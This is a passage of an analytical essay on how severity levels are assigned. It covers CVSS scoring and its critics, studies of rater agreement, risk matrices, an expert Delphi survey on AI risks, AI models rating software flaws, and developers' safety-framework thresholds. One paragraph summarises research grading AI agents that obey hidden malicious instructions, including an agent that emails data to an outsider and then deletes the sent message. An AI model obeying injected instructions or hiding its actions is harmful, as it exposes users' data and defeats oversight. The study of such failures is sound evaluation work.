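The original flaw would also score 8.8 if the attacker instead had to be on the same local network, or had to get a user to do something, because all three answers have a weight of 0.62. But the obstacles can be very different. Anyone can create an account on many public websites in a minute, while getting onto a company's local network may take a visit to the building.

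If the scope is changed, low and high privileges get the higher weights 0.68 and 0.50, and the impact formula becomes

impact = 7.52 × (combined damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined damage − 0.02)¹⁵.

The analyst then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before capping and rounding it. The flaw from the example would come to 10.73, which is capped at 10. Requiring a user account lowers the score only to 9.9, so this flaw stays Critical, even though the same change moved the first flaw from Critical to High.

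### From 2,592 combinations to five bands

The eight questions have 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 combinations of answers. The scale has only 101 values, from 0.0 to 10.0, which FIRST sorts into None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). No combination scores between 0.1 and 1.5, so the 2,496 combinations that involve some damage share at most 85 values, an average of at least 29 combinations per value.

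Some very different flaws therefore share a score. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data but do nothing else scores 7.5. A flaw that lets anyone crash the system but not read or change anything also scores 7.5, as does one that gives an attacker full control, but only under difficult conditions and with a user's help. The score doesn't reflect that a hospital might worry most about the crash and a law firm about the stolen data.

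FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to also publish the answers behind it, as a short code called a vector string. A reader who knows the code can recover all the answers. The severity bands are optional, and FIRST offers them to help set priorities.

### The critics from Carnegie Mellon

Some of the best-known critics of CVSS have also worked on it. Art Manion, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lists himself as a CVSS contributor in his slides, *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017). He, Jonathan Spring and three colleagues criticized CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and again in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021).

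Critics object first to the weights. The answers to each question are ordinal, so an attack that needs no privileges is worse than one that needs low privileges, but the definitions don't specify how much worse. The formula requires an exact amount, and it also fixes how a step on one question compares with a step on an unrelated one. Mell and colleagues quote "faster + fastest = 6", the critics' parody of this arithmetic.

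A small change to one weight can reverse the ranking of two flaws. Flaw X is the 8.8 flaw from the example, which requires a user account and causes all three kinds of damage. Flaw Y requires no account but does not affect availability, and it scores 9.1, so Y is rated Critical and X is rated High. If low privileges had a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.62, the order of the answers would be the same, but X would score 9.4 and rank above Y. FIRST's specification gives no reason for preferring 0.62 to 0.75.

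The critics also say that the formula as a whole lacks any formal or empirical justification. Between 2014 and 2015, members of FIRST's CVSS group described a set of real flaws in terms of the eight answers and sorted them into severity levels by judgement. FIRST then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. The weights and the 15th power therefore come from fitting the formula to the group's judgements. FIRST has not published the data needed to repeat this process.

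FIRST accepts CVSS scores that deviate by up to 0.5 points from the intended band. In its example, a combination meant to be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, a range that includes scores labelled Medium and Critical. FIRST says this has no simple correction, because changing a weight to fix one combination moves others away from their intended bands, sometimes by more.

Their third complaint in the 2018 paper was that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, as TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports. Some rules encourage this. According to FIRST, the payment card industry's security standard fails any system with a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. Under the version 3.1 formula, a flaw that anyone online can exploit at will, without an account or a user's help, scores at least 5.3 if it leaks any information,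 so a shop with such a flaw fails even if the information is worthless.

### Checking the formula against experts

Mell and colleagues tested the formula for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Spring, one of the formula's main critics, was the study's second author and one of the twelve experts whose judgements it used.

All twelve experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. They compared 66 combinations of answers, which covered 90% of the flaws in the national database. A program showed them two combinations at a time, and they chose whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe than the other. The researchers asked them to use their own judgement and not the existing scores.

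On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, so the researchers merged the twelve rankings by a vote. A vote for "more severe" and a vote for "less severe" on the same pair became one vote for "equal". The merged ranking had 16 steps. The researchers then looked for the scores that fit this ranking and were as close as possible to the real CVSS scores.

The two sets of scores differed by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. In 65 of the 66 cases, both scores fell in the same band. The exception was a flaw that does full damage but requires an attacker on the local network with administrator privileges. The formula gives it 6.8, or Medium, while the closest score that fitted the experts' ranking was 7.2, or High.

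This result supports using the formula to rank flaws. It answers part of the critique, since an inelegant formula can still rank flaws correctly. Mell and colleagues agree that arithmetic on ordinal answers is usually invalid, but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only for ranking. They compare the formula to an opaque box that users need to test but not understand. On this view, averaging the CVSS scores of a company's flaws is still a mistake.

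The 65 out of 66 result is much weaker evidence for the bands than it appears. The experts only compared flaws with each other and never said where High ends and Critical begins. The researchers then built the comparison scores from the CVSS scores themselves, taking a middle value for each group of flaws the experts considered equal and moving it only if the ranking required it.

If the formula halved every score, the experts' ranking would not change, and the closest scores that fit it would also be about half as large. Apart from the effect of the minimum gaps the study required between flaws of "much" different severity, the measured agreement would be at least as close as before. Yet no flaw would score above 5.0, so none would be rated High or Critical. The study therefore supports the order of the scores but provides very little evidence about the cut-offs, which payment card auditors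 and patching deadlines depend on.

The test also leaves out the other 2,430 combinations that involve damage. These are rare, but the main reason to use a formula rather than a table is to score combinations no expert has looked at.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the formula reproduces the maintainers' opinions. The maintainers could all make the same mistake, such as overrating flaws that are technically impressive but that attackers ignore. NIST (2022) acknowledged in the draft of the study that no ground truth for CVSS was available, which is why its maintainers rely on expert opinion. Comparing the formula's scores with that opinion can reveal errors in the formula, but evidence from outside the group is needed to find mistakes the experts share.

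### Version 4.0

Version 4.0 drops the weights. The maintainers instead built a ranking from expert comparisons and then attached scores to it, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The specification's acknowledgements include Manion and Allen Householder, two of the five Carnegie Mellon critics.

The new version has more questions, including whether attackers have a working exploit and how much a particular organisation depends on the system. The answers can be combined in about 15 million ways, far too many for experts to compare, so the maintainers sorted them into a few broad levels: three for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, two for the difficulty of the attack, five for the damage to the vulnerable system and how much that damage matters, three for damage to other systems, and three for the state of known exploits. This makes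 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 groups.

Experts compared combinations representing the groups and said which was more severe. The maintainers treated each comparison as a match and used Elo, the rating method for chess players, to turn the results into ratings. In chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Here, the further one group is rated above another, the more likely an expert is to judge it more severe.

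To divide the ranking into bands, the maintainers then asked more than 30 members of the CVSS group to mark the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical. Five replied, and the average of their choices became the official boundaries. The maintainers spread the ranked groups in each band over that band's old range of scores, so Critical still runs from 9.0 to 10.0.

Each group's score belongs to its most severe combination. Other combinations in the group score slightly less, by an amount that depends on how many steps down they are. For each of the five sets of levels, the calculation is

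reduction = (group's score − score of the next group down) × steps below the top / total steps in the group.

CVSS subtracts the average of these reductions from the group's score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that a set with no lower group is left out of the calculation.

In version 4.0, the flaw from the earlier example scores 9.3, which is still Critical. If the attacker has to be on the local network, the flaw drops to the next group and scores 8.7, which is High. If the attacker needs local access to the machine, the flaw is in the same group but one step lower, and scores 8.6.

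The group that scores 8.7 has three most severe members. One requires the attacker to be on the local network, one requires a user account, and one requires a user to do something without realising it. Almost the same three obstacles tied at 8.8 in version 3.1 because their weights were equal. They now tie because the maintainers put them in one group. The maintainers formed the groups before the comparisons began, so the experts could not separate the three.

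Version 4.0 answers much of the critique. The main ranking needs no weights, because experts only judge which of two combinations is worse. FIRST has published a description of the procedure and a table of the groups' scores. FIRST can also correct one group's score without changing all the others, which was impossible with the old formula.

CVSS still does some arithmetic on ordinal data. It calculates the small reductions by counting steps, as if a step from network to local-network access were as large as a step from total to partial loss of data. It also averages where five people placed the boundaries in a ranked list, which means averaging ranks, an operation Stevens warned about. The steps have a small effect, which FIRST intends to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty, but moving a boundary by a few places changes the label of every flaw between its old and new positions.

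Version 4.0 also still gives some different sets of answers the same score, although one of its aims was that changing any answer should change the score by at least 0.1. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the 9.3 flaw drops to 7.7 on a system that is behind a firewall and has software that blocks known attacks. The score stays at 7.7 if the system also runs only at certain times, which the attacker cannot control. Both obstacles belong to the set for the difficulty of the attack, which has only two levels. The first obstacle already puts the flaw in the lower level, so the calculation ignores the second.

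### Whether attackers exploit the flaws that score highest

There is evidence from outside the group of maintainers on one part of the question, which flaws attackers use. The classic test is *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, then at the University of Trento. They borrowed a method that epidemiologists used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, which was to compare smoking rates in patients who had cancer and similar patients who did not. Allodi and Massacci checked how many of the flaws that attackers had exploited had a high CVSS score, and compared this with similar flaws that attackers had not exploited.

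They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is no better than picking flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a much better warning sign, and the sale of an attack on the black market was better still. The study used version 2 of CVSS because version 3 did not yet exist.

Later figures are more favorable to the scores. FIRST published a comparison for October 2023 to promote EPSS, its separate system for predicting exploitation. The comparison covers 139,473 flaws with version 3 scores and counts those with signs of exploitation that month.

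| Base score | Flaws | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 or more (High or Critical) | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% |
| Below 7.0 | 59,449 | 686 | 1.2% |

Flaws rated High or Critical were more than three times as likely to be exploited as the rest, but the ratings were still a poor guide to what to fix. More than half of all flaws were rated High or Critical, and only about 1 in 25 of those showed signs of exploitation that month, compared with about 1 in 36 flaws picked at random.

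The two results conflict less than they seem to. Allodi and Massacci matched exploited flaws with similar ones, which removes some of the differences that make a score useful in a raw comparison. The scoring formula also changed between the two studies. Both found that a high score alone is weak evidence that anyone will attack.

It is reasonable to test CVSS scores against what attackers do, because the scores partly reflect the likelihood of attack. Exploitability accounts for 3.89 of the 9.76 points in the original example, and FIRST's specification justifies the higher score for network attacks by the larger number of potential attackers. These tests don't show how well scores track damage, since a flaw can be severe even if nobody ever uses it. A test of that would compare scores with the damage from successful attacks. Nobody can check likelihood ratings for AI catastrophes against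 observed frequencies, because none have been measured.

### The maintainers' reply

FIRST responds to most of this by saying that it never meant the base score to be used alone. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* lists, among the main changes in version 3.1, a clear statement that CVSS measures severity and must not be the only tool for assessing risk. Version 4.0 also gives the scores different names. CVSS-B uses only the base questions, while CVSS-BTE also includes threats and the organisation's own environment. FIRST considers CVSS-BTE "much closer" to risk.

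In version 3.1, the extra information about threats often made little difference. An analyst who knew that no working attack existed could multiply the base score by 0.91, which lowered the 9.8 flaw to 9.0, still Critical. An official fix from the vendor lowered the score further, to 8.5. If the reports were also so vague that nobody was sure the flaw existed, the score then fell to 7.8, which is still High. An organisation that followed FIRST's advice on threats could therefore end up with almost the same priorities as one that ignored it.

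FIRST increased the effect of threat information on scores in version 4.0, partly in response to complaints that many scores were too high. But if nobody answers the threat question, the calculation still assumes the worst case, that attackers have a working exploit, although FIRST says only 3% to 5% of published flaws have a known one.

The reply is right about what the base score means, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the customer. Vendors and the national database typically publish only base scores, because they don't know how each customer uses the product. For each new flaw, the customer has to find out whether an attack exists, where the system is and what protects it. An organisation with few security staff may have only the base score to go on.

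Customers who do the work also have to decide how each protection changes the answers. FIRST's guide suggests that a firewall can turn "network" into "adjacent", which lowers the example from 9.3 to 8.7, or from Critical to High. But the standard has no official list of such conversions, so two companies with the same flaw behind the same firewall can both follow the rules and give it different levels.

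## Whether raters assign the same level

A severity level is only useful to people who don't know the rater if another rater would choose it from the same evidence. Raters may disagree with each other or with their own earlier ratings, and they may be wrong. These problems can occur separately, because three raters who make the same mistake will agree with each other, and a rater with a fixed bias can give the same wrong level every time.

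CVSS is a good place to look for all three, because many people use it and FIRST publishes rules for answering its questions.

### How far CVSS users agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who rate flaws with CVSS version 3.1 and had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant rated four of eight flaws from written descriptions. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, because these answers depend least on how an organisation uses the product. They also chose questions and types of flaw that experienced users had called troublesome, so the results show how much raters can disagree on some common flaws. Average disagreement across all flaws may be lower.

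They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answering would produce:

coefficient = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers).

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Both kinds of cross-site scripting in the table run hostile code in a victim's browser. The "stored" kind runs when the victim visits a web page, and the "reflected" kind runs when the victim clicks a malicious link.

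| Flaw | Question | Answers (approximate) | Finn's coefficient | Answer under FIRST's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | 58% required, 42% none | 0.02 | Required |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | 76% required, 24% none | 0.25 | Required |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 | Local |
| Google Chrome | Attack vector | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 | Network |
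| Intercepted connection | Attack vector | 60% network, 30% adjacent | 0.75 | Network |
| Five of these and other flaws | Scope | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 | Changed for two, unchanged for three |

Raters split 58–42 on whether visiting a page counts as user interaction in stored cross-site scripting. At that split, two randomly chosen raters give the same answer 51% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. As in the earlier example, that one answer can decide whether a flaw is rated Critical or High.

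Most of the improvement to 0.75 for the intercepted connection comes from how the coefficient counts distance. It treats network, adjacent, local and physical as equally spaced, so a split between network and adjacent counts as a small disagreement. In the CVSS formula's weights, however, the step from network to adjacent is about three quarters of the distance from network to local, so Stevens's warning about ordinal data applies to measures of agreement too.

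Scope produced the least agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Some raters also decide on a level first, then choose answers that produce it. One participant, rating a minor weakness, arbitrarily chose "physical" as the attack vector to get a Low score. Two raters can therefore agree on a level while describing different attacks.

### The same raters nine months later

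Nine months after the first survey, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws they had rated before, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the two repeated flaws in a different severity band than the first time.

That figure counts people, but changes can also be counted by rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The share that changed ranged from 34% for a web server that reveals its version number to 56% for a missing protection on browser cookies. Ratings went up in 27 cases and down in 24, so the raters had not simply become stricter.

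A few careless people don't explain the result either. About 68% of people changed at least one of their two repeated ratings, which is what we would expect if every repeated rating had a 43% chance of changing, no matter who made it.

Wunder and colleagues chose two of the four flaws because raters had disagreed about them more than about similar ones. The other two are weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, so they arguably shouldn't get a CVSS score. Raters may change a smaller share of their ratings for ordinary flaws. But raters who reproduce their own level only 57% of the time can't, on average, agree with each other more often than that.

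### Whether the raters are right

The only standard for a correct CVSS rating is FIRST's documentation. By that standard, the scope ratings are worse than the raters' disagreement suggests. The raters split about 60–40 in favour of "unchanged" on all five flaws, although the correct answer was "changed" for both kinds of cross-site scripting. The majority was therefore right on three flaws and wrong on two, and the ratings barely distinguished flaws that change scope from those that don't.

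Years of using CVSS had no detectable relation to the number of correct answers. People who consulted the documents while rating did better, and so did people who knew the official answers to seven tricky cases. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. In one of the tricky cases, 57% thought that "availability" covers access to data, while FIRST restricts it to whether the service works. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correctness, so the questions themselves probably cause more of the errors than differences between the people answering them.

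Other researchers have compared raters' answers with the US National Vulnerability Database. In a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, 38% of ratings by 384 participants differed in severity from the database's. But the scores in such databases also come from people filling in the same form, who often know less about the product than its developers do.

Raters can assign very different levels to the same software flaw. *CVSS is dead to us*, a January 2025 post on daniel.haxx.se by Daniel Stenberg, describes a dispute over a flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg is curl's lead developer, and his team had rated the flaw Low because it caused trouble only in special circumstances. The team doesn't use CVSS, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds missing scores to public records of flaws, scored the flaw itself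 and gave it 9.1, or Critical.

Stenberg learned of this from friends who had seen news reports about a critical flaw in curl. He filed a correction asking CISA to lower the score at least to 5.3, which he had managed to get from a CVSS calculator. Less than ninety minutes later, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation. The rating had gone from Critical to Low, with Medium proposed in between, although the flaw itself had not changed.

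Stenberg's team isn't a neutral judge, because he is a party to the dispute and curl's payments to people who find flaws depend on severity. CISA's second score supports the team's rating, but CISA gave it after a complaint, so it isn't independent confirmation. The dispute does show that CISA's first score was a poor guide to its second. The first score also affected others, because security scanners raise alarms above a set score and some companies have contracts that require them to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days. Stenberg expected some websites to keep calling the flaw critical long after the correction.

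He blames the system as much as the staff. The public database gained more than 40,000 flaws in 2024, and no agency can have experts on every product. He would prefer each user or distributor to set a score for their own use. Those scores would be more accurate, but there would no longer be one level that everybody shares.

### How readers understand the levels

Even when raters agree on a level, readers may not understand how it compares with the others. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this with 2,699 people in the UK. The matrices were modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category covers chances about five times as large as those in the category below. Participants answered 18 questions comparing hypothetical flood risks, such as which of two risks had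 the larger reduction in likelihood.

In the first experiment, 1,426 participants saw either one of three matrices or a short paragraph of text. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with the text 7.21, a difference that could easily be chance. People given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did detectably better than the text group, but averaged only 7.75. Participants had little trouble reading off where a risk sat, averaging 6.5 to 6.8 correct answers on eight basic questions, but found it much harder to work out how far apart two risks were.

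The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Half the participants saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. The average score was 7.61 with the first labels and 10.39 with the second. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

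*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the experiments, reports that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the matrix with growing cells. Even with both growing cells and the better labels, people got about 7 of the 18 questions wrong.

Most participants were members of the public with little experience of matrices, and professionals may do better. But the result suggests that people treat levels numbered 1 to 5 as evenly spaced even after being told they are not. The better labels work only where each step is fivefold, which in the Register is true of likelihood but not of impact, which is only ordinal. Nobody has established how much worse Critical is than High for an AI model, so labels such as 25 and 125 would imply a ratio that the developer had made up.

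### What 272 experts meant by "catastrophic"

AI risks have no official answer to compare ratings with. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, so after each round participants saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round. Each rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

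For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years, so they did not have to pick just one. The scale defined every level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
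| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

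The harms grouped at the same level don't match well in severity. Election interference is at the same level as a loss of $10,000, and a loss of $50 billion has no level. The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to count, or imagined different chains of events leading to the same level.

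The experts' written comments support the warning. One expert commenting on discrimination by AI was thinking of governments that target minorities, while another was thinking of decisions about jobs, credit and healthcare. A third, commenting on AI that works worse for some groups, gave the example of a kidney test that underestimates how ill some patients are. Two raters can agree on every fact and still choose different levels if one counts all the resulting deaths and the other counts only those beyond what the likely alternative would cause.

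Risks with the same average severity rating can also differ in ways that matter to anyone deciding whether to hold back a model. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (races between developers or states) both had a mean severity of 3.49, but experts on average gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%.

Experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. The published ranges can make this disagreement look smaller than it was, because they show the uncertainty in the panel's mean rather than the spread of individual answers. For dangerous capabilities, the range was 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts had expertise in this risk, so a range this wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe close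 to zero, and others far above the mean.

The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A middle level may therefore mean that most experts consider a risk moderate, or that they are divided and the median falls in the middle.

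The forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can check them yet. The researchers cite earlier work in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Closer agreement among the 272 respondents would not have removed either problem.

### AI models as raters

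AI models can rate far more cases than people can. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards people for finding software flaws. A rating counted as correct if it matched the level agreed between the software's vendor and the finder. The best combination of model and prompt was correct for 50% of the reports, while always answering Medium would have been correct for 39%. Further training of small models raised the figure to at most 56%, but with settings chosen using the same test reports. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may well do better.

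The direction of the errors is probably the more lasting result. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues argue convincingly that a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low rating requires grounds for believing that no worse route exists, which a report on a flaw rarely provides. In one case an attacker could overwrite files, and the finder mentioned that this might let the attacker plant access keys. The flaw disclosed no data, so the agreed answer for confidentiality was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer chose "high".

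A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar inference in a small test on four reports. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the finder had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers rewrote the report to separate the finder's claims from what they had demonstrated, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

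The score of 6.1 may not have been too high. Huntr's score for this flaw was 8.1, which included the account takeover, and the national database's was 3.5. The two sources gave different scores for three of the four flaws and different levels for two. Nobody has measured how often independent experts would agree on the 240 reports, so we can't tell how many of the models' answers marked wrong are model errors rather than cases where experts would also disagree.

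AI judges agreed much more closely in Owiredu-Ashley (2026), *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, which grades what an AI agent did after reading malicious instructions hidden in its data. The scale runs from 0 for no harm to 6 for a chain of harmful actions that gets worse at each step. Level 3 is irreversible harm to the user alone, level 4 is an effect on someone else, and level 5 is giving another party new access. Three models from different companies independently graded records of 188 episodes. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that applied the scale by fixed rules matched each judge's level in 86% to 97% of cases.

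Yet all three judges assigned level 4 to every episode that the program placed at level 6. This barely affected the agreement score because there were only three such episodes. The program placed 173 of the 188 episodes at level 0 or level 4, and none at level 1 or 2. The high agreement mostly shows that the judges could distinguish a harmless episode from one that affected an outsider, which is much easier than choosing among seven levels.

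Owiredu-Ashley calls the missed chains a blind spot, but the judges' scores can reasonably be defended. In the paper's example of level 6, an agent emails data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. The paper's own table of actions puts the email at level 4 and the deletion at the milder level 3. The judges were also told to score "the single worst outcome", so the fault may lie partly in the scale. Measuring agreement among the judges could not have revealed the discrepancy. Comparing their scores with the program's revealed it but did not show which were right.

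### What to publish with a level

The simplest improvement is to publish the individual ratings. Suppose seven reviewers assess a model, and one chooses Critical, four High and two Medium. "High (1 Critical, 4 High, 2 Medium)" fits on one line and shows readers that another panel might have chosen differently. Neither an average of 2.86 nor a confidence range for that average would show this. Publishing the ratings is little extra work for an AI developer, which releases few models and usually has several people examine the evidence anyway.

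Small panels of raters are unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of qualified reviewers would answer one way and 40% the other, as with scope in CVSS, a majority of five randomly chosen reviewers will give the minority answer almost a third of the time.

Reviewers should also record their ratings before they discuss the case. After a discussion, agreement may reflect the influence of a senior colleague as much as the evidence. Publishing the ratings from before and after would show how much the discussion changed them. Agreement in a survey of a developer's own staff may also partly reflect arguments they have all heard at work.

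It also helps to know what the reviewers disagreed about. More testing may settle a disagreement over how to read a test result, but a disagreement over what a level means requires rewriting its definition. If each reviewer wrote a sentence describing the harm they had in mind, readers could see whether the same level stood for different events, as it could in the Delphi study. Separate votes on each condition for a level would also let outsiders see whether the discursive dilemma affected the outcome.

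Organisations that rate many cases, such as CISA, could regularly slip old cases in among new ones, as Wunder and colleagues did, and publish how often the level changes. Developers have fewer cases, but they could give an old file of evidence to a new panel. Where AI models do some of the rating, their ratings should be reported separately, because models from different companies can make the same mistake, so three matching answers may be little stronger evidence than one.

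Finally, a published level should come with a note on what anyone has checked it against, such as official rules, later incidents or an independent review. Levels for catastrophic harm from AI would often need a note that nobody has checked them against anything yet, even when every reviewer agreed.

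## How AI developers' safety frameworks define and assign levels

AI developers write their own rules for assigning levels to their models and publish them in safety frameworks. These frameworks describe which abilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them and what safeguards those abilities require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

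Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own policy and uses High and Critical levels. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law and sorts abilities into Tiers 1 to 3.

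| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | CBRN threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold per domain | High and Critical; Tiers 1 to 3 | "Tracked" levels for significant harm, "critical" levels for severe harm |
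| Evidence | Tests of ability and behaviour, argued through in a Risk Report every three to six months | Tests with preset pass marks, then expert red-teaming, consultations and outside tests | "Early warning" tests, expert assessments, monitoring after release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; an Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes | The "appropriate governance function" |
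| What a level triggers | Safeguards Anthropic plans for itself, and stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A review of the remaining risk before release, and a recommended level of security |

The labels don't match across companies, or even within OpenAI. Google's "CBRN uplift level 1" is its highest level for weapons, and a model that reaches it could contribute to severe harm. A model in OpenAI's Tier 1 for the same domain gives little more help than a search engine would, or minor help to experts. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyber offence has almost the same definition as Critical in its Preparedness Framework.

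Some of the levels are also very wide. Tier 1 for cyber offence includes both models that are no more useful than public resources and models that give "material technical assistance" to active attacks using known methods. A higher level also doesn't always mean more harm. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ability could open unprecedented new ones. On these short definitions, a model that made a familiar kind of attack a hundred times more common could stay at High, while one that opened a new route but caused less total harm would be Critical.

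### Three thresholds for weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people without rare expertise make biological weapons, so this threshold is a good one for comparing their wording.

| | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
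| How much help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly help" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| What it helps them do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and deploy them | Develop, prepare or carry out a CBRN attack |
| Harm required | Not part of the tier's definition | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
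| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | No generative AI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree on every test result and still assign different levels. Suppose a model enables biology graduates to grow a known pathogen but doesn't help them spread it. OpenAI's Tier 2, read literally, applies because creating the threat is enough. Anthropic's threshold doesn't apply, because it also requires help with deploying the weapon. Whether Google's definition applies depends on an estimate of expected harm, which may be small if hardly any of these graduates would manage to spread the pathogen on their own.

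The amount of help is the vaguest part of each definition. OpenAI illustrates "meaningful" with examples, such as advice comparable to talking to an expert, but doesn't say how much more often novices have to succeed. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" either. A statistically significant result in an uplift trial isn't enough to show that a model helps "significantly", because statistical significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect.

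Suppose 20% of people complete a task without the model and 40% complete it with the model's help. With 25 people in each group, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual test, even though the success rate doubled. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise from 20% to 22% would easily be significant. A company that waited for a statistically significant result from a small trial could miss a large increase in danger.

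Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons in more detail. The threshold applies when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Reviewers still have to judge whether the model can "functionally substitute" for the specialist, but if they disagree, they will at least have the same team and the same kind of disaster in mind.

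### The choice of baseline

A model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's, for its novel weapons threshold, is the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% of the time with the best models of 2023 and 28% of the time with models that are already public. With a new model, they complete it 30% of the time. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points against the 2021 baseline, 15 against the 2023 baseline and 2 against the models that are already public. Any of these figures could be a valid measure of how much the model helps.

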